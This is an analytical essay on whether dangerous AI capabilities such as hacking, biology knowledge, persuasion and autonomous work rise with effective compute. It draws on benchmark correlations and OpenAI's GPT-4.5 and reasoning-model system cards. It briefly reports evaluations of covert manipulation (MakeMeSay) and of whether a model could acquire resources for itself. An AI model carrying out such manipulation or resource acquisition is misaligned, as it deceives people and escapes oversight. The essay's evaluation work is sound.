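# Do dangerous AI capabilities advance in step with effective compute?

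## What is effective compute, and why would dangerous capabilities follow it?

Effective compute measures how much training an artificial intelligence (AI) model has had. It is the amount of arithmetic performed during training, multiplied by a factor for how much the training methods improve on a fixed, older method. A developer who uses no more arithmetic than last year but has found better methods will usually get a better model, and effective compute measures that improvement. Researchers use it to describe and forecast progress in AI. Some developers have also used it to decide when a new model needs testing for dangerous abilities, which makes sense only if those abilities grow with effective compute.

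Dangerous capabilities are skills that could cause or enable severe harm. Offensive cyber skill is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Testers measure it with capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string, and with cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a chain of attack steps. Biological skill covers the knowledge and laboratory judgement that could help someone make a weapon. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do, potentially in millions of conversations at once. Skill at long autonomous work is usually measured by time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

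### Training compute and prediction loss

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a total, like the distance a car has travelled, not a measure of the computer's speed. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists the training of xAI's model Grok 4 as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a single A100 some 50,000 years.

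The first and usually largest stage of training is pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its average prediction error is the loss. Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and researchers call the formulas that describe this scaling laws. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a law that Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed in 2022:

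L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data. L₀ is the error that no amount of training removes, since text is partly unpredictable. Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, so more compute allows for more parameters, more text or both, which shrinks the two fractions. They shrink slowly, and each further cut in loss of the same size takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. People in the field therefore talk about compute in multiples and powers of ten.

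### How better methods count as compute

The formula has no place for better methods, so Ho and colleagues added one. They replaced N with an "effective" number of parameters, N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year of the model, Y₀ a reference year and α′ the rate of progress, and they treated the training text in the same way. A model from a later year then counts as if it were bigger and had read more than it really had. Putting the two effective quantities into 6ND gives effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, has the shorter version:

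effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

To find the efficiency gain of one particular method, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps. Train a model with compute C, without the method, and record its performance. Train with the same C and the method, and record the higher performance. Estimate C′, the compute that would reach that higher performance without the method. The gain is then

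compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose a developer trained its old model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that serve as the baseline. It trains a new model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods with a compute-equivalent gain of 4. To match the new model with the old methods, the developer would have needed 4 × 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.2 × 10²⁶. Effective compute has therefore grown twelvefold, while physical compute has tripled.

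### How fast the two ingredients grow

Physical compute is the better-measured part of effective compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that it has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020 for frontier language models (the most advanced of their time), with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

The older estimate is that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about 3 each year. Ho and colleagues made this estimate in 2024 by fitting their extended formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because the data stop in 2023 and the analysis deliberately excludes everything developers do to a model after pre-training.

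In later work from Epoch AI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that better methods multiply effective compute by about 6 each year. Their paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a general capability score fitted to results on 38 benchmarks, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To estimate how much the score rises with compute when methods stay the same, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and found an average slope of 0.168 points per unit of log compute. Better methods were adding about 0.297 points a year at the frontier, so the yearly gain is exp(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6 times. This estimate depends heavily on the slope. Taken separately, the three families imply gains of about 5, 4 and 20 times a year, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

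Other recent guesses are higher still. The Epoch AI essay estimates 10 times a year when work after pre-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though its author concedes that the guess might change from one day to the next. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. That figure measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls. Some of the reduction may come from distillation, the training of a small model on a larger one's output, which lowers the compute needed for old capabilities without by itself producing new ones.

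If physical compute grows fivefold a year and better methods contribute a factor of 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A methods factor of 6 makes that 30-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more cautious 10, the rounded product of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. Multiplying the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges (4 × 1) and then the high ends (6 × 50) gives a range of 4 to 300. Both extremes are unlikely, but two competent analysts could easily disagree severalfold about the effective compute of the same new model. Whether effective compute predicts hacking ability is a separate uncertainty.

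An annual average also fits individual developers badly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute required for a given capability differs between developers by up to 61 times. A method's value can also depend on the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it displaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a lenient loss target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. They therefore write the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a constant. Their experiments were tiny, and their figures for large models rest on an extrapolation across about five powers of ten. Still, a developer who measures a gain of 4 in a small trial has no guarantee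 of the same gain in the full run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and calls the simple product of algorithms and compute a misspecified model, but allows that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up.

### The one-number hypothesis

Suppose all these measurement problems were solved and every model had an agreed effective compute, E. The claim that dangerous capabilities follow it can then be written exactly. For each capability i there is a fixed function fᵢ, and any model's score on that capability is

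scoreᵢ = fᵢ(E)

"Fixed" means the same curve holds for every developer, year and training recipe. Different capabilities can have quite different curves. Exam knowledge might climb steadily while exploit-writing stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A hazardous skill that appears late and suddenly is therefore compatible with the hypothesis, provided it appears at the same E in every model.

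*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) comes closest in the literature to stating this idea formally. It proposes that model families share a small set of underlying capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into them. This is a looser claim than that a single number can represent capability, because a small set may include more than one. Ho and colleagues do use a single number in their 2025 paper, but they say outright that the assumption is false and that they adopt it for simplicity.

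The hypothesis fails when a method helps some skills more than others. If gᵢ is the compute-equivalent gain of a method on skill i, and C is physical compute, then the effective compute for skill i is gᵢ × C. All skills share a single E, as the hypothesis requires, only if gᵢ is the same for all of them.

Take two skills, answering general exam questions and finding exploitable flaws in software, and three imaginary models.

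| Model | Physical compute | Gain on exams | Gain on exploits | Effective compute, exams | Effective compute, exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scaled up | 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| New methods | 3 | 4 | 40 | 12 | 120 |

Calculating effective compute from exam results gives the scaled-up model and the new-methods model the same value, 12, because they do equally well on exams. But the new-methods model is as good at finding exploits as a system with ten times as much effective compute. Calculating from exploit results would therefore give it a value of 120, which is far too high for its exam performance. If the new methods had instead done nothing for exploits, the model's effective compute for hacking would be 3, and a figure of 12 would exaggerate the danger.

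In practice, the same improvement can help some skills more than others. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text raised scores on science and engineering benchmarks as much as using about 5 times the compute would have. On mathematics, the equivalent was more than 67 times the compute. Heim and Koessler conclude that effective compute gives regulators only as good a guide to risk as the performance measure used to calculate it.

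A method whose gain depends on the size of the training run is less of a problem for the hypothesis. If the gain changes with size in the same way for every skill, a single number can still represent effective compute, though it is harder to calculate.

Several techniques could plausibly produce unequal gains. Developers choose the text used in pre-training, and can add computer code or remove biology papers. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to teach it to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. It works most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, often measured in tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.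 The same model with the same E can score differently under a small and a large token budget, so fᵢ(E) has a definite value only once the testers have fixed the scaffold and the budget.

### Why anyone would expect it to hold

The argument for a link is that dangerous capabilities depend on general abilities. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code and work out what it does on unusual input. Troubleshooting a failed laboratory procedure requires broad knowledge of biology and the habit of ruling out causes one by one. Persuasion requires facts, fluent language and some understanding of what the listener already believes. Harmless work uses these abilities too, and a model picks them up from ordinary training text as it learns to predict code, textbooks and arguments. Davidson and colleagues observe that extra pre-training compute tends to help across many kinds of tasks, whereas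 improvements made after pre-training are often specific to one domain.

Long autonomous work depends on general reliability. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but they show how a modest general improvement could greatly lengthen a model's time horizon.

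Heim and Koessler reason that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. They defend compute as a first filter for regulators but call it a "very crude proxy" for risk, because each of these correlations is imperfect. Performance on some tasks has fallen as models grew, though it sometimes recovered with further scale. Capabilities can also jump, or seem to jump, while loss falls gradually. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many attackers there are and how well their targets defend themselves. The one-number hypothesis concerns only what a model can do, so it leaves open how much damage would follow.

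The argument from shared ingredients seems to be a good reason to expect that a much more generally capable model will also be a more capable hacker, but it gives no reason to think that hacking can improve *only* through general capability.

### Three meanings of "in step"

The claim that dangerous capabilities move in step with effective compute can mean different things. The weakest version is that, of any two models, the one with more effective compute is also better at hacking, biology and so on. This requires every fᵢ to rise with E, and any exceptions to be too small to reverse the order of two models.

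A stronger claim is that residuals are small. A residual is how far a model's score on one capability lies above or below what its general level predicts. If so, an analyst should be able to estimate roughly how good a model is at hacking from its effective compute, and knowing who built the model, or how, should improve the estimate only a little.

The most demanding claim is that the residuals are small enough for the decision at hand. Suppose a company has a compute-indexed trigger, a rule that it tests its models each time effective compute grows by a factor of 4. Suppose also that a model's effective compute for hacking can differ from its general effective compute by up to a factor of 4 in either direction. Among models whose general effective compute spans a factor of 10,000, with models and deviations both spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the two quantities would still correlate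 at about 0.96, which most researchers would consider very strong. Yet a model could reach the hacking ability expected at the next testing point before the test was due. With effective compute growing 15 to 30 times a year, a factor of 4 amounts to five or six months of progress. If a model were instead worse at hacking than its general effective compute predicts, the company would only run an unnecessary round of tests.

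## How closely do different capabilities rise together?

If a single quantity E governs every capability, models that do well on one test should also do well on the others. Researchers can check this without knowing any model's effective compute. They need only a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard test that many models have taken).

### The common factor in benchmark scores

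The usual way to analyse such a table is principal component analysis (PCA). The analyst first rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates merely because its scores are more spread out. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from one model to another, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. That sum is the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and later components follow the same rule. Each one accounts for some share of the total variance. When every pair of k benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is

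share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For twelve benchmarks the share runs from about 8%, if they have nothing in common, to 100%, if they agree perfectly.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied PCA to scores on twelve benchmarks, which ranged from medical exam questions to school mathematics. The scores came from 27 base models, which had completed only pre-training, and 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. The first component explained 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. For the chat models, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.675. With twelve benchmarks, the formula gives 70% for that correlation, so the large first component mostly reflects the fairly strong agreement between pairs of benchmarks.

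Ren and colleagues used each model's position on the first component as its capability score and compared these scores with physical training compute. They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100% when the models rank in the same order on both quantities and about 0% when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 96.5% for base models.

They made the same comparison for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for knowledge useful to an attacker. Ren and colleagues wanted a high score to mean a safer model, so they inverted the WMDP results, and their published correlations carry minus signs. With the scores turned back round, the figures for chat models are:

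| Test | Rank correlation with training compute | Rank correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 83.0% | 81.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 77.2% | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs (social stereotypes) | 2.8% | 28.5% |

Scores for hazardous knowledge correlated with compute even more closely than GPQA scores did. CrowS-Pairs scores barely correlated with it, so the method does not produce a high correlation for every benchmark. This evidence supports the one-number hypothesis for 2024, at least for what models know.

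WMDP measures only knowledge, though. A model can pick out the correct description of an attack technique and still be unable to carry out the attack on a live system, where first attempts often fail. Learning to predict text also prepares a model fairly directly to recall facts, so WMDP may be the kind of hazardous-capability test whose scores are most likely to track compute. All the models in the sample predate the spread of reasoning training.

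The correlations also leave more room for error than they seem to. Ren and colleagues had compute estimates for 21 of the chat models. With that many models, a rank correlation of 85.7% means that a model's compute and cybersecurity ranks typically differ by about three places.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

PCA needs a complete table, and most tables of benchmark scores are full of gaps, because hardly anyone runs a 2020 benchmark on a 2025 model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem. In the paper behind it, Ho and colleagues give each model one number and each benchmark two, and predict every score from them:

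score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m (not its compute), D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units above it should score 98%. Near the top of the curve, even a large gain in capability raises the score only slightly.

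Two models with no benchmark in common can still go on the same scale, because models released between them have scores on both the older and the newer benchmarks. Ho and colleagues chose the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models. Only differences between C and D matter, so they had to fix a zero point, and they used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test. Epoch AI now calculates the public index from 41 benchmarks and has separate versions for software engineering and mathematics. There is also a Cyber-ECI, which uses only cybersecurity benchmarks.

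The index is calculated without compute or release date, so any correlation with them is not built in. It does assume that each model has a single general capability, and the residuals show how well that assumption holds. The formula accounted for 81% of the variance on average (an R² of 0.81) on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. One of the poor fits was SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on it than its general capability predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things.

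They also tried to predict time horizons, measured by the evaluation organisation METR. This is a harder test than WMDP because a model has to do long autonomous work, not just know about it. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and got an R² of 0.85 on the rest. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data was only 0.62. A general index therefore predicts long autonomous work better than a typical individual test does, which is good evidence that general ability matters for such work. The predictions are still not very precise. If time horizons in a sample have a standard deviation of a factor of 6, an R² of 0.85 leaves a typical error of about a factor of 2.

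Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for two in different categories. Epoch AI's methods note swaps these last two figures, but its summary is explicit about which is which. The gap is small, so a coding test predicts scores on a mathematics test nearly as well as scores on another coding test. Individual benchmarks' correlations with the ECI had a median of 0.90 and a low of 0.46, but these correlations are partly automatic because the same benchmarks go into the index.

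With a rank correlation of 0.73, two benchmarks will still put about one pair of models in four in opposite orders, if both sets of scores follow bell curves. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and with five models, two unrelated tests would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine. The median over many pairs of benchmarks varies much less by chance than the correlation for any single pair.

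### How the choice of models inflates the agreement

Correlations depend heavily on which models are in the sample. In the earlier example, where hacking ability deviates by up to a factor of 4, the correlation was 0.96 among models spanning a factor of 10,000 in general effective compute. With the same deviations, the correlation falls to 0.64 if the models span only a factor of 10, and to 0.45 if they span a factor of 4, although hacking ability is equally hard to predict in all three cases. Companies and regulators mostly need to compare the newest models with each other or with their immediate predecessors, so the narrow ranges are the relevant ones.

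Most of the published correlations come from samples that span a wide range of models. The chat models in Ren and colleagues' sample had between 0.5 billion and 180 billion parameters. Epoch AI warns that its own figures also span a wide range, and points out that the METR results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any sensible test would rank those two correctly.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured how much of the agreement between tasks remains after correcting for model size, using 19 reasoning tasks and a large sample of models from a public leaderboard. The average rank correlation between two tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that a model's number of parameters predicted. Size therefore explains some of the agreement, but most of it remains. The remainder could come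 from more training text, better methods or later fine-tuning, any of which might improve scores on many tasks at once. Effective compute includes the first two, so a common factor that remains after correcting for size is roughly what the one-number hypothesis predicts.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, corrected for time instead. Across five benchmarks and 19 models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed only how far each model lay above or below that line. The first component's share fell to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive. General improvement over time therefore inflates the common factor but doesn't fully explain it.

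Benchmarks can share a common factor without that factor closely tracking compute. In Kearns's data, the largest factor looked like a stand-in for model size, yet size accounted for only 47% of its variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69. For individual tasks, the share ranged from 12% to 52%. Compute would probably have explained more of the variance than parameter count did, since two models of equal size can be trained on very different amounts of text. These figures are well below the 96.5% that Ren and colleagues found for base models, but the two studies used different measures and samples.

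Using effective compute instead of physical compute can make the link between compute and capabilities look tighter than it is. If an analyst calculates a model's effective compute from its general capability score, the two will agree by definition. To test the link, the analyst has to check whether skills left out of the calculation, such as exploiting software flaws, also rise with effective compute.

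A rank correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the models are. Suppose three models have general capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, and can exploit 1, 2 and 90 flaws in a test set of 100. The rank correlation is perfect, and it would still be perfect if the third model could exploit only 3. A new model that comes first in both rankings never lowers the correlation, however far its hacking ability exceeds what we would expect from its general ability. Unexpectedly high hacking ability is the most worrying kind of deviation for safety.

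### Signs of more than one dimension

A single component seems to explain less of the variance in newer benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay on the data behind the ECI, reports a PCA restricted to benchmarks created in 2023 or later. The first component explained only about half the variance, though its weights were all positive and fairly even. The second was only just larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model works through many steps on a computer, and negative weights to very hard mathematics and to tests of video and image understanding. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness". OpenAI's GPT-5 was at the low end.

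The evidence for this second component is thin, and the analysis filled gaps in the table with estimates from similar models, which may have affected the result. But if the component is real, two models with the same general score could differ in the kind of skill that hacking requires, because breaking into a network also takes many steps on a computer.

Krakauer argues that the common factor has been weakening. On the five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released between April and September 2024. Only four benchmarks had enough scores for models released after that, when reasoning training arrived. On those four, the first component explained 64% of the variance, compared with 92% and 80% in the two earlier periods. Krakauer attributes this to developers beginning to specialise, having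 all previously followed the same recipe of larger models and more text.

The decline may be real, but the data can hardly establish it. The two earlier five-benchmark samples contain seven models each, and the 64% figure rests on four. With only four models, the first component would hold at least a third of the variance even if the scores were pure noise. Krakauer treats the 64% figure as descriptive, and in none of his tests did a second component exceed what chance would produce. He also argues that the passage of time cannot explain the fall from 92% to 77%, but this argument is weaker than it looks because the first period lasted about a year and the second only six months. Shorter periods tend to contain more similar models, which lowers correlations. Saturation could also lower them, because as scores bunch up near 100%, the remaining differences owe more to chance and faulty questions.

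Krakauer also reports that most benchmarks become negatively correlated once he removes the common factor, which he interprets as a trade-off, for example between knowledge and coding. Much of this negative correlation follows from the arithmetic of his method. His five benchmarks have almost equal weights on the first component, so removing it amounts to subtracting each model's average from its scores. The five remainders must then add up to about zero, which gives them an average correlation of around −0.25, close to the −0.24 he found. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics went with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic went with short programming tasks, which suggests at least two groups of skills beneath the general factor.

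If one number is too few, an index can have several. Each model then has a set of abilities, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and each benchmark has a weight for each of them:

score(m, b) = σ(a_b1 θ_m1 + a_b2 θ_m2 + … − d_b)

Performance on a multiple-choice biology test might depend almost entirely on a knowledge axis, while performance on a cyber range might depend mostly on an axis for long practical tasks. Kearns compared his data with random data of the same size and concluded that they supported five factors. Krakauer could not confirm even a second factor, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because a much larger sample can reveal much weaker patterns. In Kearns's preferred model, three of the five factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the variance that tasks share.

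Different sets of axes in a multi-axis index can fit the same scores equally well, because rotating the axes and adjusting the weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged. An axis with a label such as "practical skill" therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices, especially if most models have scores on only a few of the tests. If there are several axes, no single figure can measure how good a model is at everything, but all the axes may still rise with compute. In Kearns's analysis, model size explained between 38% and 55% of the variance in each of the three large factors.

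### Knowledge and code respond differently to training

Benchmark tables can only show how finished models differ. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained their own models, which let them hold compute fixed and vary how it was divided between model size and training text. At each of nine compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes and found the size with the lowest prediction error on each skill. At a given budget, the best model for factual questions was larger, and trained on less text, than the best model for code, their stand-in for reasoning.

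This could have been a result of the training text, of which about 58% was rich in facts and 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the mixture at the smallest budget, raising the share of code from about 11% to more than 80% and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. The best model size for both skills changed with the mixture. But when each skill had the same share of relevant text, the best model size was still larger for factual questions than for code. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code and so take up more of a model's capacity.

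Two models trained with the same compute can therefore have different strengths, depending on how the developer divided the budget. It is uncertain how much this matters for large models. The choice of test data changed the best model size by more than 30% at the smallest budget, and by less, though still more than 10%, at the three largest. The largest run used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The experiments also concern the best way to divide a budget, so they do not show that knowledge and code improve at different rates as the budget grows.

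According to a footnote in the paper, adding more code to the training text reduced the error on code by more than moving up to the next compute budget did. In terms of the one-number hypothesis, the choice of text produced a compute-equivalent gain on code that the amount of compute alone would not show.

### Deep and contingent explanations

The Epoch AI essay offers two explanations for why scores rise together. In what its author calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but customers want all of them and developers have the money to pursue them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

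Psychologists have had a similar argument for over a century about why people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. Krakauer notes that the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. Some psychologists think a single mental capacity causes the correlation. Others think each test draws on many small abilities and scores correlate because the tests share some of them, which would make general intelligence a useful summary of the scores rather than their cause.

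The best evidence for the deep world in AI is that early language models, trained only to predict ordinary web text, overtook systems that researchers had built for particular language tasks. The WMDP results also support it, since hazardous knowledge rose with compute even though developers had little commercial reason to teach their models about weapons. That inference is not conclusive, because hazardous biology overlaps with textbook biology, which developers did want their models to know.

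The second component is itself evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding and other practical computer work, and its models became unusually good at those things without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. The essay treats this as only a bit of evidence. It gives more weight to the fact that developers are paying heavily for specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability improved everything. But that training might still carry over to other tasks. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise a model for specific benchmarks without making it better across the board. If several companies did this with the same popular benchmarks, the scores would rise together even without a deeper ability behind them.

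To tell the two worlds apart, the essay proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that models have not seen in training, and checking whether scores on it follow general capability, as they should in the deep world. But outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice. A developer could run a cleaner test by giving one of two copies of a model extra training in a single field, then comparing both copies on fields the extra training did not cover.

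Whether the correlation between capabilities is deep or contingent matters more for dangerous capabilities than for most others. If it is deep, a rise in general capability would be a warning about every dangerous skill, including those nobody had tried to teach. If it is contingent, the correlations measured so far would hold only while developers kept dividing their efforts in much the same way. Hacking would then improve quickly because it shares so much with software engineering, which customers pay for, but practical skill at making biological weapons could lag for years and then jump when a developer invested in laboratory data.

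## What happened when reasoning training was scaled instead of pre-training?

If a single number such as effective compute determined every dangerous capability, it would not matter how a developer raised that number. OpenAI unintentionally ran a rough test of this in early 2025. It gave much the same tests for dangerous capabilities to one new model whose strength came mainly from very large pre-training and to several whose strength came largely from reasoning training.

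The pre-trained model was GPT-4.5. OpenAI (2025) called it "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet" and finished training it with methods similar to those used for GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time. The reasoning models were o1 (December 2024), the smaller o3-mini (January 2025) and deep research (February 2025), an agent that searches the web and writes reports. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), deep research runs on an early version of o3, a later reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks to teach deep research to search, read files and run Python code.

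### How large the step in pre-training was

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's size or training compute. Interconnects' newsletter essay *GPT-4.5* estimates that the model used about 10 times as much training compute as GPT-4. This estimate rests on an acknowledged guess that it had five times as many parameters and was trained on twice as much text.

OpenAI's description of GPT-4.5 implies a large increase in effective compute over GPT-4, but the size of the increase is unclear. In the system card, its report on the model's capabilities and risks, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". If that refers only to better methods, and the newsletter's guess about physical compute is right, GPT-4.5 had at least 100 times the effective compute of GPT-4. If it refers to methods and physical compute together, the figure is nearer 10 times.

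GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said that OpenAI had meant to call the model GPT-5, but that it never improved across the board as much as that name would have implied. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned at the launch that the model "won't crush benchmarks".

The original *GPT-4.5 system card* stated that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" and that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most tests of dangerous capabilities. Kahn reports that OpenAI deleted the "not a frontier model" line within hours, for reasons that remain unclear, and Interconnects also found it missing from the updated card. The risk ratings did not change. The web version of OpenAI's card still rates the model Low for cybersecurity and autonomy, and Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological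 and nuclear weapons. Deep research was rated Medium in all four categories and was the first OpenAI model to reach that level in cybersecurity.

### The scores, skill by skill

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed or games it won. The comparison figures come mostly from OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), *o3 mini system card* and *deep research system card*. The CTF scores for deep research are those without web access.

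| Test | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFs, high-school level | 53 | 46 | 61 | 82 |
| CTFs, collegiate level | 16 | 13 | 21 | 55 |
| CTFs, professional level | 2 | 13 | 21 | 47 |
| Agentic tasks | 40 | – | – | 78 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 38 | 48 | 39–61 | 68 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory errors) | 18 | 24 | 23 | 28 |
| BioLP-Bench (laboratory errors) | 29 | 33–34 | 38 | over 38 |
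| Virology troubleshooting | 56 | 59 | 53 | 55 |
| WMDP, biology | 85 | 86 | 86 | 90 |
| MakeMeSay (social manipulation) | 72 | – | 62–73 | 24 |

The gap is widest in hacking. OpenAI generously counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 attempts. If attempts were independent, a model with only a 5% chance of success on each would still solve a challenge 46% of the time. GPT-4.5's score of 2% on professional-level challenges therefore means it could do almost nothing at that level. The test set had just over 100 challenges across three levels, so 2% is probably one challenge, and o1's 13% perhaps half a dozen. Luck could explain much of the difference between those two models, but it cannot explain deep research's 47%.

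GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o1 on the high-school and collegiate challenges. This may be because broad knowledge of standard techniques is enough for many of these easier challenges, whereas the professional ones require a model to notice that its plan has failed and form another. This can be only part of the explanation, because OpenAI reports that even o1 sometimes failed to change strategy.

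The agentic tasks involve working in a computer terminal, for example to install an AI model and make it available to other programs. OpenAI uses them to judge whether a model could acquire resources for itself. GPT-4.5 completed about half as many of these tasks as deep research did. METR put GPT-4.5's time horizon at around 30 minutes. In METR's quick tests of autonomy and AI research, the model scored between GPT-4o and o1.

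On freelance software tasks, GPT-4.5 trailed deep research by much more when writing code than when judging other engineers' proposals. It completed 20% of the coding tasks, compared with about 46% for deep research. When the task was to choose the best of several proposals, GPT-4.5 scored 44% and deep research scored 51%.

Biology shows a much smaller difference. For its version of ProtocolQA, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from an existing dataset and removed the answer options. Each question describes a common laboratory procedure that contains a serious error, gives the result of carrying it out, and asks for the fix. GPT-4.5 scored 18%, below every reasoning model, but all of the models scored well below the median expert's 42%. On the 350 virology questions, which are multiple-choice and include images, all four models scored between 53% and 59%, above the human average of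 40%. The WMDP scores are even closer together, apart from deep research's 90% with web access. In the 2024 data, WMDP scores followed training compute closely, but by early 2025 the biology questions had become too easy to distinguish models whose hacking scores differed by a factor of 20.

### Different strengths, including in persuasion

The ranking is reversed on the persuasion tests. In MakeMeSay, one model has to get another to say a secret codeword without making it suspicious. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games, while deep research won 24%, fewer than the older GPT-4o.

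The o3-mini results contradict the idea that pre-training makes models persuasive and reasoning training does not. OpenAI reports that o3-mini won 73% of its games before safety training, and the 62% in the later deep research card seems to be its score afterwards. OpenAI remarked at the time that success in the game appeared to correlate with intelligence. Deep research then did badly despite strong results elsewhere, so the cause is more likely to be something particular to deep research, such as its training to write long, structured reports, than reasoning training in general.

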